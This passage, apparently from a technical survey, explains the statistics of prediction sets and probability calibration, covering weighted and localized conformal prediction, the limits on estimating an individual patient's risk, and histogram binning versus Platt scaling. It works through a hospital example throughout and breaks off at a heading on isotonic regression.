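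Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, artificially changing the mix of test cases. Ordinary split conformal coverage averaged 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it, while weighting brought it back to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial, because a few heavily weighted cases contribute most of the information. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

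( Σ w(X_i) )² / Σ w(X_i)².

In the hospital example this is about 900 out of 1,000.

A hospital usually has to estimate the ratio from unlabelled records of both populations. Errors in the estimate can reduce marginal coverage by at most half the average absolute error in the ratio, according to a result of Lei and Candès cited in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026).

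Pournaderi's results concern the coverage that a single calibration set gives. Earlier bounds scaled with the largest weight, B, as if the calibration set were B times smaller. In his example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old population and about 1% of the new one, so its members have weight 21. Under those bounds, 10,000 cases would count as fewer than 500. He proves that B can be replaced by the average weight over the fraction α of the new population with the largest weights. For a 95% coverage target, α is 5%. Only about a fifth of that top 5% belong to the subgroup, so the average weight is 5.2.

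For the hospital whose small group doubles, his bound limits the shortfall to 3.7 points for 95% of calibration sets, compared with 7.7 from a simple bound that uses only the largest weight. Without the shift, the sharpest general bound at this sample size was 2.8 points. Aiming above 90% by the bound again gives 95% confidence of reaching 90% coverage.

No way of choosing the threshold can avoid some loss of precision. Pournaderi proves that for any shift there is a distribution of scores for which the coverage error is at least of order

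√( (1 + χ²) · α(1 − α)/n ),

where 1 + χ² is the average of w(X)² over the old population. The effective calibration size is therefore about n/(1 + χ²), which agrees with the rule of thumb. Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, find matching upper and lower bounds in a special case where the new population has a single input. If that input has probability 10% in the old population, 1 + χ² is 10 and the 1,000 calibration patients count as 100, which is simply the number who share the input. When the new population has K separate inputs that each need their own threshold, the effective size falls by a further factor of K.

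### Calibrating on similar patients

A doctor might prefer an interval based on patients similar to the one being treated. *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) shows that even marginal coverage can fail if we simply weight each calibration score by how similar its patient is to the new one and take the weighted 90% quantile.

In one of her examples, 31% of patients are of a common type whose outcomes the model predicts perfectly. The other 69% are split equally among 20 rarer types with large errors, and each rare type counts as similar only to itself and to the common type. Among the neighbours of a rare patient, 90% are then of the common type and have zero error. The local 90% quantile is therefore almost zero, so the intervals miss nearly all rare patients, and overall coverage is about 31%. With more rare types, coverage can be arbitrarily low. If the neighbourhoods are too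 small, thresholds are often infinite and coverage is too high instead.

Guan corrects this by adjusting the quantile level. For each candidate outcome, her method takes each of the n + 1 patients in turn as the centre of a neighbourhood and finds the lowest level at which at least 90% of them would have been covered. Because this calculation handles all patients alike, it restores marginal coverage for every distribution. Coverage near a particular input still depends on further assumptions.

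Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, keep the 90% level but choose the centre of the neighbourhood at random. Suppose the new patient is 62. The method draws an age uniformly between 57 and 67, say 59, and calibrates on patients aged 54 to 64. Every patient in that range was equally likely to produce a draw of 59, so given the draw, the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients in the range. Coverage is therefore at least 90% for each value of the draw, and also on average over all patients. Centring the neighbourhood on 62 would break this exchangeability, because the new patient, unlike the calibration patients, would always be exactly in the middle.

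The guarantee applies to patients who drew the age 59, whose actual ages may differ. Hore and Barber derive approximate coverage within neighbourhoods defined by patients' actual values, such as a five-year age band, and under covariate shifts that are smooth enough. The approximation is worst near the edges of a band, where patients can draw an age outside it. Because the draw is random, two patients with identical records can get different intervals.

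Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, place this method in one framework with the standard and weighted ones. Each method reveals part of the information about the data and uses the conditional distribution of the rest. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) uses a perturbed input to choose among several source populations, such as different hospitals. As with other changes of population, the miss rate at a given perturbed input can exceed α by at most the distance between the distributions of patients near that input in the chosen source and in the test population. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

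In all local methods, a smaller neighbourhood is more relevant but contains fewer patients. Bugni, Canay and Kim (2026), in *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics*, study split conformal prediction using only the k nearest of n cases. If the outcome's distribution varies smoothly with d inputs, coverage at a fixed input drops by at most order √k · (k/n)^(1/d). Ignoring the constant, this is 2.7 percentage points for one input and 28 for two when n = 1,000 and k = 9, the fewest cases that give a finite 90% interval. Bugni and colleagues also prove a sharper bound for this use, but patients with many recorded inputs rarely have close neighbours in a sample of 1,000.

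### Limiting how many neighbourhoods have poor coverage

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, aim for coverage that is good in most neighbourhoods. For a neighbourhood f, let m(f) be its smoothed miss rate, the average miss rate with each patient weighted by closeness to the centre. If we draw neighbourhoods at random from a chosen distribution, their target is

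( E[ m(f)^k ] )^(1/k) ≤ α.

With k = 1, this condition bounds only the average miss rate. Higher values of k penalise large miss rates more heavily, and as k grows the condition approaches a bound on the miss rate in every neighbourhood.

With k = 2, the method has to estimate the square of a miss rate. At a single input this would take two independent outcomes, but when inputs never repeat there is only one. Smoothing solves this because two different patients can provide information about the same neighbourhood. The method splits the 1,000 calibration patients into 500 pairs and draws a random neighbourhood for each pair. A pair contributes the product of its patients' weights if the prediction sets miss both patients, and zero otherwise. The method then chooses the smallest threshold at which the normalised average of these contributions, plus a small correction, is at most α².

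The guarantee is distribution-free and holds in finite samples, even though the method normalises the weights with an estimate from the training data. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the smoothed miss rate reaches ε, taken over both neighbourhoods and calibration sets, is at most (α/ε)^k. At a 90% target (α = 0.1), the probability of a miss rate of 20% or more is therefore at most 1/4 when k = 2 and 1/8 when k = 3, compared with 1/2 under marginal coverage alone.

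The method still applies one threshold to everyone's score. Suppose the hospital treats its two groups as the neighbourhoods and draws them in proportion to their size. Ignoring sampling error, the condition with k = 2 raises the common threshold from 8 to about 13.4 mmHg, which gives 68% coverage in the small group and 99.9% in the large one. Separate thresholds of 22 mmHg for the small group and 6.7 mmHg for the large one would give 90% in both. Lee and Ren's approach is therefore most useful when the groups are unknown or the score already adapts to the input.

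### Better scores

Everything so far in this section changes the threshold. The alternative is to choose a score whose distribution is nearly the same at every input, so that one threshold suits everyone. The best-known example is conformalised quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019. For a 90% target it works as follows:

1. On the training data, estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcome at each input, q_lo(x) and q_hi(x).
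2. Score each calibration case by max( q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x) ). This is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the estimated band, and it is negative if the outcome falls inside.
3. Compute the split conformal threshold from these scores, and widen the band by that amount on each side, or narrow it if the threshold is negative.

Marginal coverage is 90%, as with any score. If the estimated quantiles are close to the true ones, coverage is also close to 90% at each input. But the calibration step adds the same amount to the band for every patient, so it cannot correct a band that is too narrow for some patients and too wide for others.

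*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications*, by Min, Peng and Zou, divides a method's coverage error at an input into three parts. The first comes from estimating the score, and the second from computing the threshold on a finite calibration set. The third remains even with unlimited data if the method's target threshold differs from the right one at that input. The table gives the size of each part, leaving out constants and logarithms, where d is the number of input variables, h is the width of the neighbourhood and p is the number of regression coefficients. The entry for the regression of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès is for the average error over inputs.

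| Method | Estimating the score | Calibration | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan's local method | 1/√(nh^d) + h | 1/√n | None |
| Hore and Barber's randomised method | None | 1/√(nh^d) | h |
| Conformalised quantile regression | Error of the trained quantiles | 1/√n | None |
| Gibbs, Cherian and Candès's regression | (p/n)^(1/3) | 1/√n | Depends on the best fit within the class |

For the two local methods, the best choice of h gives a total error of order n^(−1/(d + 2)). Halving this error takes 8 times as many cases with one input and about 4,000 times as many with ten. Conformalised quantile regression doesn't need these extra cases for calibration, but it can need many more for training, because quantiles that depend on ten inputs are also hard to estimate unless the quantiles have a simple structure.

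These rates depend on assumptions that a hospital cannot verify from its data. The cases must be i.i.d., and the estimated score must approach a fixed ideal score as the training set grows. Replacing one case must barely change the score. The scores must be bounded, with a density that stays above some positive level, and their distribution at each input must have no jumps. For conformalised quantile regression, the crucial assumption is that the trained model converges to the true quantiles.

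Isaev and colleagues give a bound for finite samples that shows how much depends on the trained model. If the outcome's density never exceeds D at any input, and each estimated quantile is off by at most e on average over inputs, then with 95% probability the average gap between coverage at an input and 90% is at most

4De + √( log(80)/(2n) ) + 1/n

for the hospital's 1,000 calibration patients. The last two terms come to 4.8 points. If D is 0.05 per mmHg and the quantiles are off by half a millimetre on average, the first term adds another 10 points. More calibration data cannot reduce it. Nor can the hospital measure e without knowing the true quantiles.

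On the crime data, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès found that conformalised quantile regression had the right coverage on average but departed from 90% when they weighted communities by individual inputs. This happened with both a linear quantile model and a random forest, though the linear model's errors were fairly small. When they kept the same scores but replaced the single threshold with their randomised regression, coverage was 90% under each of these weightings, and the intervals were about as long as before.

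## Why an individual's probability cannot be pinned down

When an outcome is 0 or 1, a valid prediction set can tell a patient very little. At a 30% risk, a fixed set needs both outcomes to reach 90% coverage, even if the hospital knows the risk exactly. It would be more useful to report the risk itself,

π(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

with a margin of error. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked whether any method can provide such a margin without distributional assumptions. When inputs never repeat, the answer is that the margin must stay wide however many cases the hospital collects, unless nearly all risks are close to 0% or 100%.

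### An interval for the risk must also contain the outcome

Barber's requirement is mild. The method gives each new patient an interval C(X) such that

P( π(X_{n+1}) ∈ C(X_{n+1}) ) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution.

The probability averages over calibration sets and new patients, as in marginal coverage, so at a 90% target the interval may miss the true risk of one patient in ten. Marginal coverage is easy to achieve for outcomes, which the hospital eventually observes, but the hospital never observes a patient's true risk.

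Two hospitals can have different individual risks but records that look the same. At the first, every patient has a 50% risk. At the second, a fair coin toss settled the outcome for each possible input in advance, so every patient's risk is either 0% or 100%. If no two patients share an input, both hospitals' records are lists of different inputs, each with an outcome equally likely to be 0 or 1. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives a version of this example about rain. Either each day has a 50% chance of rain, or God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, and no one can tell which from rainfall data alone.

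A distribution-free method has to work at both hospitals. At the second one, a patient's risk equals their outcome, so the interval must contain the outcome for at least 90% of patients. The same is true at the first, because the method has no way to distinguish the two hospitals. Barber's theorem generalises this to any distribution with nonatomic inputs. An interval with the guarantee above also contains the outcome Y with probability at least 1 − α. An interval from 45% to 55% contains neither 0 nor 1, so a method with a 90% guarantee can give such an interval to at most a tenth of patients. Vovk and colleagues had proved a closely related result in 2005.

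The proof uses the same kind of large pool as the argument about coverage in large subgroups. Each input occurs only once in the pool, so the risk at that input equals that patient's outcome, and an interval that contains the risk also contains the outcome. Samples from a large enough pool are almost indistinguishable from samples from the real population, so the result also holds for that population.

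The same proof works if we give each pool member any risk between 0 and 1, as long as the risks average π(x) at each input x. So for any random number Z whose mean is π(X) and which is otherwise unrelated to the calibration data, the interval must contain Z with probability at least 1 − α. This stronger requirement determines how wide the interval must be.

### The minimum width

Suppose every patient has a 50% risk, and let Z be uniform between 0 and 1, so that its mean is 50%. A 90% interval must contain Z with probability at least 90%. The probability that a uniform number falls in an interval is the interval's length, so the average length must be at least 90 percentage points. This bound holds however many calibration patients there are. A rule that outputs the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 90%, and an empty interval otherwise, also achieves the bound.

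If everyone has the same risk t, and t is above α but no more than 50%, the minimum average length is

1 − α/(2t).

For a 30% risk and a 90% target, the minimum average length is 83 percentage points. Suppose 40% of patients have no risk and the risks of the other 60% are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average risk is 30%. The average length is smallest when the interval always contains zero, so that all the permitted misses fall among the 60%. Those misses can be 10% of all patients, so the interval covers 50/60, or 83%, of this group. For evenly spread risks, coverage equals average length. The best rule draws a number V uniformly between 0 and 1 and reports the interval from 0 to 3V, cut off at 1. This interval contains 30% whenever V is at least 0.1, but two thirds of patients get the full range.

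The minimum is lower for rare outcomes, falling to 50 points at a risk of 10%, 25 at 5% and 5 at 1%. It is the same for a risk above 50% as for its complement, so 75% has the same minimum as 25%. In the hospital where 900 patients have a 25% risk and 100 have a 75% risk, the minimum is therefore 80 points in both groups, and dividing the misses differently between them cannot lower it.

Barber also gives a data-based procedure, which trains a model on half the cases and sorts the rest into bins by predicted risk, with 13 bins at n = 1,000. It then estimates the complication rate in each bin, shifts the estimate towards 50% for safety, and applies a randomised rule like the one above. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, and if its predictions converge to the true risks, the interval's average length approaches the minimum. Even a perfect model therefore cannot bring that average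 below 83 points when everyone's risk is 30%. The same obstacle limits which recalibration methods can have distribution-free guarantees.

### Repeated inputs and the birthday problem

If the hospital recorded only ten equally common input values, it would have about 100 patients for each and could estimate a 30% risk with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Lee and Barber study the cases between this easy one and inputs that never repeat in *Distribution-free inference for regression*.

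The two imaginary hospitals can be told apart once patients share inputs, because two patients with the same input always have the same outcome at the second hospital but differ half the time at the first. Telling them apart therefore depends on the number of matching pairs. If inputs are spread evenly over M values, each of the 499,500 pairs of calibration patients matches with probability 1/M. With a million values, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5, and 61% of samples contain no match. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday because they form 253 pairs. Since n patients form about n²/2 pairs, there are many matches when M is far below n² and almost none when M is far above it.

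Inputs are rarely spread evenly, so Lee and Barber define M as the effective support size, the smallest number of input values that account for a chosen share of the population. They prove that the average length of any distribution-free interval for the mean outcome at each input is at least a constant times

min( M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), 1 ).

The constant depends on how much outcomes vary among patients with the same input. Knowing exactly how common each input is does not help, because the difficulty concerns only the outcomes. The figures below assume 1,000 patients and equally common inputs.

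| Input values, M | Expected matching pairs | New patients with an unseen input | M^(1/4)/n^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,995 | Under 0.01% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 99.9% | 1.00 |

In the middle row, nine in ten new patients have an input that no calibration patient had, but the matching pairs within the calibration data are still useful. Lee and Barber's procedure starts with a model trained on separate data and uses these pairs to measure the model's average error. If two patients share an input and the model predicts a risk of m for both, the product (Y₁ − m)(Y₂ − m) has mean (π − m)², the squared error at that input. Averaging over about n²/(2M) pairs leaves noise of order √M/n in the squared error, and taking the square root gives M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

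The procedure then puts the same margin around every patient's prediction. By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of patients can have an error more than ten times the average, so a small average error justifies a narrow margin for most patients. The average gives no specific information about a patient whose input never appeared in the data.

The intervals shrink to zero only if the model's own error does too. Because the constants are large, the published procedure at a 90% target gives everyone the full range from 0 to 1 until n passes roughly 160,000, even with a perfect model. Lee and Barber acknowledge that their construction may not be optimal. Their lower bound is also loose. For 50% risks and inputs that never repeat, it requires a width of only 7 points, compared with 90 for Barber's bound. The theory therefore places the transition near n² but gives little indication of how narrow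 a particular hospital's intervals could be.

### The same limit for medians

These results require outcomes to lie in a known range. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, a distribution-free interval for its mean must contain any given number with probability at least 1 − α, even when inputs repeat. This is because a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous value could move the mean to any number, yet that value would almost certainly not appear in 1,000 records.

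Rare extreme values hardly affect the median, so it does not have this problem. But *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) proves that when inputs never repeat, any distribution-free interval for the median outcome at each input must also contain the outcome itself with probability at least 1 − α. The pool argument works again because each input in the pool has a single outcome, which is also its median.

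They also prove a partial converse, that a prediction interval with 95% coverage contains the median for at least 90% of patients. When an interval misses the median, it lies entirely on one side of it and so misses at least half the outcomes at that input. The miss rate for medians is therefore at most twice the miss rate for outcomes. The hospital can get such an interval from split conformal prediction by using the 951st smallest score instead of the 901st. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, this gives ±1.96σ for the median, which is wider than the ±1.645σ that covers 90% of outcomes.

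In two of the three simulations, with 5,000 cases each, such intervals covered the median more than 99% of the time. The third was designed to be difficult, with slightly under half the outcomes at zero and the rest on a jagged curve, so the median followed the curve. Coverage there fell to about 90%, and a quantile-regression forest without the conformal step reached only 84%. The intervals are wider than many distributions require because the guarantee has to hold for all distributions.

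### Assumptions that restore inference

As with prediction sets, if risk changes smoothly with the inputs, we can estimate a patient's risk from similar patients instead of identical ones. Barber cites the standard error rates. When there is a limit on how quickly the risk can change with d inputs, averaging over nearest neighbours in a sample of n patients gives an error of order n^(−1/(d + 2)). Ignoring constants, this is 10 percentage points for one input and 56 for ten when n = 1,000. A logistic regression, which assumes a particular formula linking the inputs to the risk, has an error of order √(d/n) if the formula is right. For ten inputs and the same n, this is 10 points.

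Turning such a rate into an interval requires knowing how smooth the risk is. Jang and Candès (2023), in *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression*, note that the smoothness constant must be assumed and call such assumptions "empirically unverifiable". For example, a model that gives everyone a 50% risk is exactly right at the first imaginary hospital and wrong by 50 points for every patient at the second, but it passes any check against the records equally often at both. Data can show that a model is wrong, for instance if it predicts an average risk of 30% among patients over 65 and half of them have complications. But passing such checks does not show that the risks are smooth. A doctor may have good reasons to think they are, but those reasons come from medical knowledge, not from the 1,000 records. The hospital can, however, check the average coverage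 of prediction sets directly on new patients.

Jang and Candès suggest changing what is estimated. Their example is a study of 164 men who took varying proportions of their prescribed dose of a cholesterol drug. They estimate the median fall in cholesterol among men who took about half the dose, giving more weight to those closer to half. They doubt that a population of men who took exactly 50%, to any number of decimal places, exists. One of their methods has a finite-sample guarantee with no assumptions about the distribution. Another has an approximate guarantee that usually held in simulations once the effective sample size reached 10 to 20. The hospital could report the average risk among patients like the one being treated, if it states which patients count as similar.

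### What "your risk is 30%" refers to

The probability π(x) is the complication rate among patients who share the record x. Whether each patient also has a risk of their own is a philosophical question. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and added that the risk is different for each woman. She read the figure as a fact about herself, but Dawid (2014) points out in *On Individual Risk* that it appears to come from a genetics company's website, which gave the group of people with mutations like hers a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70.

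Some philosophers would defend her reading. Karl Popper held that a particular coin toss has a propensity to land heads, much as arsenic has a propensity to kill. David Lewis described objective chance by its role in reasoning. Someone who learns only that the chance of an event is 60% should be 60% confident of it. Statisticians can use the idea without settling what a chance is. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, describe a model in which each person has their own risk, which may be impossible to observe, and the group's risk is the average. This fits how people think about medical progress, since when a new blood test splits a group into patients at higher and lower risk, they naturally say that those patients already differed. On this view, Barber's theorem describes a real quantity that cannot be determined from the data.

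Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. The main difficulty is the reference class problem, which arises because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates. He asks how likely a student called Karl is to fail a statistics exam. The answer could be Karl's failure rate across all his exams, the failure rate of all students in statistics, or Karl's failure rate over repeated attempts at that exam. Each can be a reasonable basis for a bet, given different information. Adding detail does not obviously settle the matter, since the group of matching people eventually shrinks to Karl alone, and with enough detail his risk might become 0 or 1.

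Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, extends this view to all probabilities, arguing that each depends on which features are considered and on a rule for turning them into a number. Even the odds at roulette depend on ignoring how the ball was thrown, and in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the outcomes better than those odds. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) similarly denies that there is a true P(Y | X) for machine learning to recover in social settings.

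An experiment on ovarian tumours shows how much such choices can matter. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues estimated the risk of malignancy for the same 100 patients with 59,400 models at each of several training sizes (*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, 2025). When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training cases, and 4 points with 10,000 largely synthetic ones. When the modelling method, the measurements and the hospital supplying the training data also varied, the span still averaged 39 points with 10,000 cases, and for one patient it was 99 points. Average performance across patients hardly changed. Some of this spread reflects real differences between hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö, so it overstates the disagreement about any single population. Barreñada and colleagues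 still consider such models useful for improving decisions across a population.

When two models disagree about many patients in the same population, data can show that at least one is wrong. Roth and colleagues collect the patients for whom one model's predictions are clearly higher than the other's. Suppose there are 100 of them and the models' average predictions are 20% and 40%. The observed complication rate must differ from at least one of these averages by 10 percentage points or more, which is about two standard errors. Correcting that model for the whole group reduces its squared error, and repeating the process leads to two models that agree about nearly everyone. Both may still be wrong, since they could agree on 50% for every patient at the hospital where coin tosses settled every outcome. For the few patients still in dispute, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of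 experts or using the more favourable prediction.

Dawid proved a related result for infinite sequences of forecasts. If two forecasters use the same information, and each is calibrated within every subset of cases that can be selected using that information, their forecasts must converge. The information therefore almost determines individual risks, but only in the limit, because changing the forecasts for any finite number of patients would not affect calibration.

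A risk of 30% can be useful even if it doesn't describe a hidden property of one patient. Höltgen shows that if predictions add up to the right number of events among cases with the same possible gains and losses, they also give the right total for those gains and losses. A hospital that treats 100 such patients can plan for 30 complications without knowing who will have them. Dawid suggests basing an individual's forecast on only a few suitable characteristics. The forecast then ignores some of what the hospital knows about the patient, but there are enough similar patients to test it.

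## Recalibrating predicted probabilities

A hospital with 1,000 records can make its predictions match the complication rate among patients who receive the same prediction, though it cannot determine each patient's own risk. Recalibration does this after training, without changing the model. It uses the calibration set to learn a function that turns each output f(X) into a new probability h(X). The goal is approximate calibration, which means h(X) is within ε of E[Y | h(X)]. A method can guarantee this for every distribution only if it maps different outputs to the same prediction.

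### Histogram binning

Zadrozny and Elkan introduced histogram binning in 2001. The version that Gupta and colleagues analyse works as follows:

1. Split the calibration patients at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, choose cut points that divide the model's outputs into B bins with equal numbers of patients.
3. In the second part, calculate the proportion of patients in each bin who had the complication.
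4. For a new patient, find the bin that contains the model's output and report that bin's proportion.

Bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, would be simpler, but some of them might contain hardly any patients.

The model's outputs only determine which patients share a bin. If they are all twice as high as they should be, the bins still contain the same patients, so the reported rates don't change. If the model's ranking of patients is worthless, every bin has about the same rate, and the new predictions are calibrated but uninformative. Either way, the hospital only has to estimate B proportions, which requires no assumption about the distribution.

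Let π_b be the true complication rate in bin b, π̂_b the observed rate and N_b the number of patients behind it. Gupta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − η, every bin satisfies

|π_b − π̂_b| ≤ √( 2V̂_b ln(3B/η) / N_b ) + 3 ln(3B/η) / N_b,

where V̂_b = π̂_b(1 − π̂_b) is the variance of the outcomes in the bin. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that ignores the variance, √( ln(2B/η) / (2N_b) ). The table compares them for ten bins and η = 0.1.

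| Patients per bin | First bound, 50% complication rate | First bound, 2% complication rate | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 points | 22 points | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 3.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |

With 100 patients per bin, the second term of the first bound alone is 17 points, so Hoeffding's bound is better at any complication rate. The first bound is useful for large bins in which complications are very rare or very common. Hoeffding's bound of 16 points covers the worst of ten bins, so it is less pessimistic than a single proportion's standard error of 5 points may suggest. If the true rate is 50% everywhere, the worst bin will be off by more than about 13 points in one calibration set in ten.

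### Setting the bins and the rates with the same patients

If the hospital splits its calibration set and uses half the patients to choose the cut points, only about 50 per bin remain, and the Hoeffding bound rises to 23 points. The bins will also differ in size by chance. With ten bins, the general result of Gupta and colleagues guarantees at least one patient in the smallest bin only once the remaining data include about 1,060 patients.

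The original method of Zadrozny and Elkan used all the patients for both steps. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that this barely weakens the bounds, even though the cut points then depend on the same patients whose outcomes determine the rates. Suppose the hospital has 1,001 patients and puts its only cut point at their median output. Given the value of the median, the 500 patients below it behave like 500 independent draws from the part of the population with outputs below that value, so the hospital only has to leave out the patient exactly on the cut point. With ten bins, it leaves out nine patients instead of half the calibration set.

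If outputs never tie, every bin's reported rate is then within

√( ln(2B/η) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true one with probability at least 1 − η, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. A small random perturbation takes care of ties. For the hospital with ten bins, the bound is 16.4 points. If the guarantee only has to hold for the bin of one randomly chosen new patient, the bound falls to 12.3 points. The expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between prediction and outcome frequency, is at most √(B/(2n)) on average over calibration sets, or 7.1 points.

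With ten bins, the older analysis, which split the data, required about 17,500 patients to guarantee that a new patient's prediction is within 10 points with 90% probability. Gupta and Ramdas reduce this to 1,500, or 2,900 if the guarantee must hold in all ten bins at once. In an experiment on credit-card defaults, 500 cases were enough without splitting the data, and 1,000 with splitting. With 1,000 cases, about 79% of test cases had predictions within 5 points of the observed rate when the method reused the data, compared with 63% when it split the data.

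### How many bins to use

Using more bins distinguishes more levels of risk but leaves fewer patients in each bin. Suppose that the hospital's true risks are spread evenly between 0% and 60% and that the model ranks patients perfectly, even if its probabilities are wrong. The table shows the result of binning with 1,000 calibration patients and no split.

| Bins | Patients per bin | Error bound for all bins (η = 0.1) | Expected mean squared error |
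|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.210 |
| 2 | 500 | 6.1 points | 0.188 |
| 5 | 200 | 10.8 points | 0.182 |
| 10 | 100 | 16.4 points | 0.182 |
| 20 | 50 | 24.7 points | 0.184 |
| 50 | 20 | 42.6 points | 0.189 |

Predicting every patient's true risk would give an error of 0.180. Five bins come close to that, and beyond ten the noise in the estimated rates outweighs the benefit of extra detail. Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 cases, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, though they describe the choice as subjective.

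Gupta and colleagues also adapt the method to a known covariate shift by weighting each calibration patient by the likelihood ratio w(X), as in weighted conformal prediction. For example, a bin with 100 patients at 75% risk and 100 at 25% has a complication rate of 50%. If the high-risk group grows from 10% to 20% of admissions, the weighted rate is 60%, which is correct for the new population. Their error bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, and that square is about five here.

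The bounds above assume that the sample size doesn't depend on the outcomes, so they aren't guaranteed to hold if a hospital keeps adding patients until the bounds are narrow enough. Gupta and colleagues give a bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously. With 1,000 patients in each of ten bins and a 50% complication rate, it is about 19 points, compared with 7 for the earlier bound.

### Why one-to-one maps have no distribution-free guarantee

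Many popular methods fit a smooth curve instead of using bins. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's output. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every prediction by the same constant. Both curves are strictly increasing, so two patients with different outputs still have different predictions afterwards. The method changes the number attached to each group of patients but never merges groups, which means that

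E[Y | h(X)] = E[Y | f(X)].

If the model's outputs never repeat, each group contains at most one calibration patient. Gupta and colleagues show in four steps that no such method can then have a useful distribution-free guarantee:

1. Suppose h(X) is within ε of E[Y | h(X)] with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution. The interval from h(X) − ε to h(X) + ε then contains E[Y | h(X)] with at least that probability.
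2. Because the map is one-to-one, the same interval contains E[Y | f(X)].
3. When f(X) is nonatomic, Barber's theorem about intervals for individual risks applies with the model's output in place of the input. The interval must therefore also contain the outcome Y with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Take a population with a 50% complication rate at every output. With probability at least 1 − 2α, the interval contains both 50% and Y, which is 0 or 1, so it is at least 0.5 long. Its average length is then at least 0.5(1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α.

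At α = 0.1 the interval must be at least 40 points long, so ε can't be below 20 points however many patients' records the hospital collects. Barber's sharper result for 50% risks raises the minimum length to 90 points and the minimum ε to 45. The argument applies to any model whose possible outputs fill an interval, such as logistic regression. It doesn't apply to histogram binning, because the predictions take only B values, each shared by many patients.

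Platt scaling would do very well in the population of step 4, since it would give almost everyone a prediction near 50%. But the hospital couldn't distinguish that population from a coin-toss population like the one described earlier, with one toss per output, where the same predictions would be wrong by 50 points for everyone.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, extend the result to all procedures, including ones that are not one-to-one. They define the effective support of a forecast as the smallest number of values that account for a chosen share of its predictions. If a procedure guarantees an expected calibration error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − η for every distribution, its effective support is at most n² with probability at least

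1 − 2e(ε + η + 1/n)/σ²,

where e is about 2.718 and σ² measures how much outcomes vary among patients with the same input. An error that vanishes as n grows therefore requires predictions that mostly repeat. The limit is n² because of the same birthday problem as with repeated inputs.

The theorem tells us little when the guarantees are modest. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, its lower bound on the probability is negative. If every patient's risk is 50% and the hospital demands ε = η = 0.001, the probability that half the predictions take no more than a million values is at least 87%. A million is still far more than the ten values that histogram binning would use.

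### When Platt scaling works

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as Platt scaling perform well in practice. Their theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution. Platt scaling is accurate if the true complication rate follows, or nearly follows, a logistic curve in the model's output.

When that assumption holds, Platt scaling is more accurate than binning on small samples because it estimates only two coefficients. In the population with risks between 0% and 60%, a two-coefficient curve of the correct form fitted to 1,000 patients would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the rates in ten bins.

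When the assumption fails, more data doesn't remove the error. Suppose a model predicts risks of 10%, 25% and 50% for three equal groups of patients, whose true rates are 10%, 10% and 70%. Even with unlimited data, the best logistic curve in the log-odds predicts about 4%, 22% and 64%, while histogram binning with a bin for each group would find the correct rates. Rossellini and colleagues give a similar counterexample in which the model's output is 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% with equal probability. With only four outputs, each prediction is repeated many times, so the error comes from the shape of the curve. Rossellini and colleagues also propose a modified version of Platt scaling that corrects such errors as the sample grows, when calibration error is measured by a weaker measure than ECE.

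The hospital can combine Platt scaling with binning. Gupta and Ramdas found that applying Platt scaling before binning helped in their credit experiment. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues proposed an alternative that replaces each Platt-scaled prediction with the average of the Platt-scaled predictions in its bin. Predictions vary less within a bin than outcomes do, so the number of cases needed grows roughly with (ln B)/ε² instead of B(ln B)/ε². But any error in the logistic curve carries over to the bins. Gupta and colleagues recommend binning last and calculating each bin's rate from observed outcomes, because the distribution-free guarantee then holds even if the curve is wrong.

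### Isotonic regression

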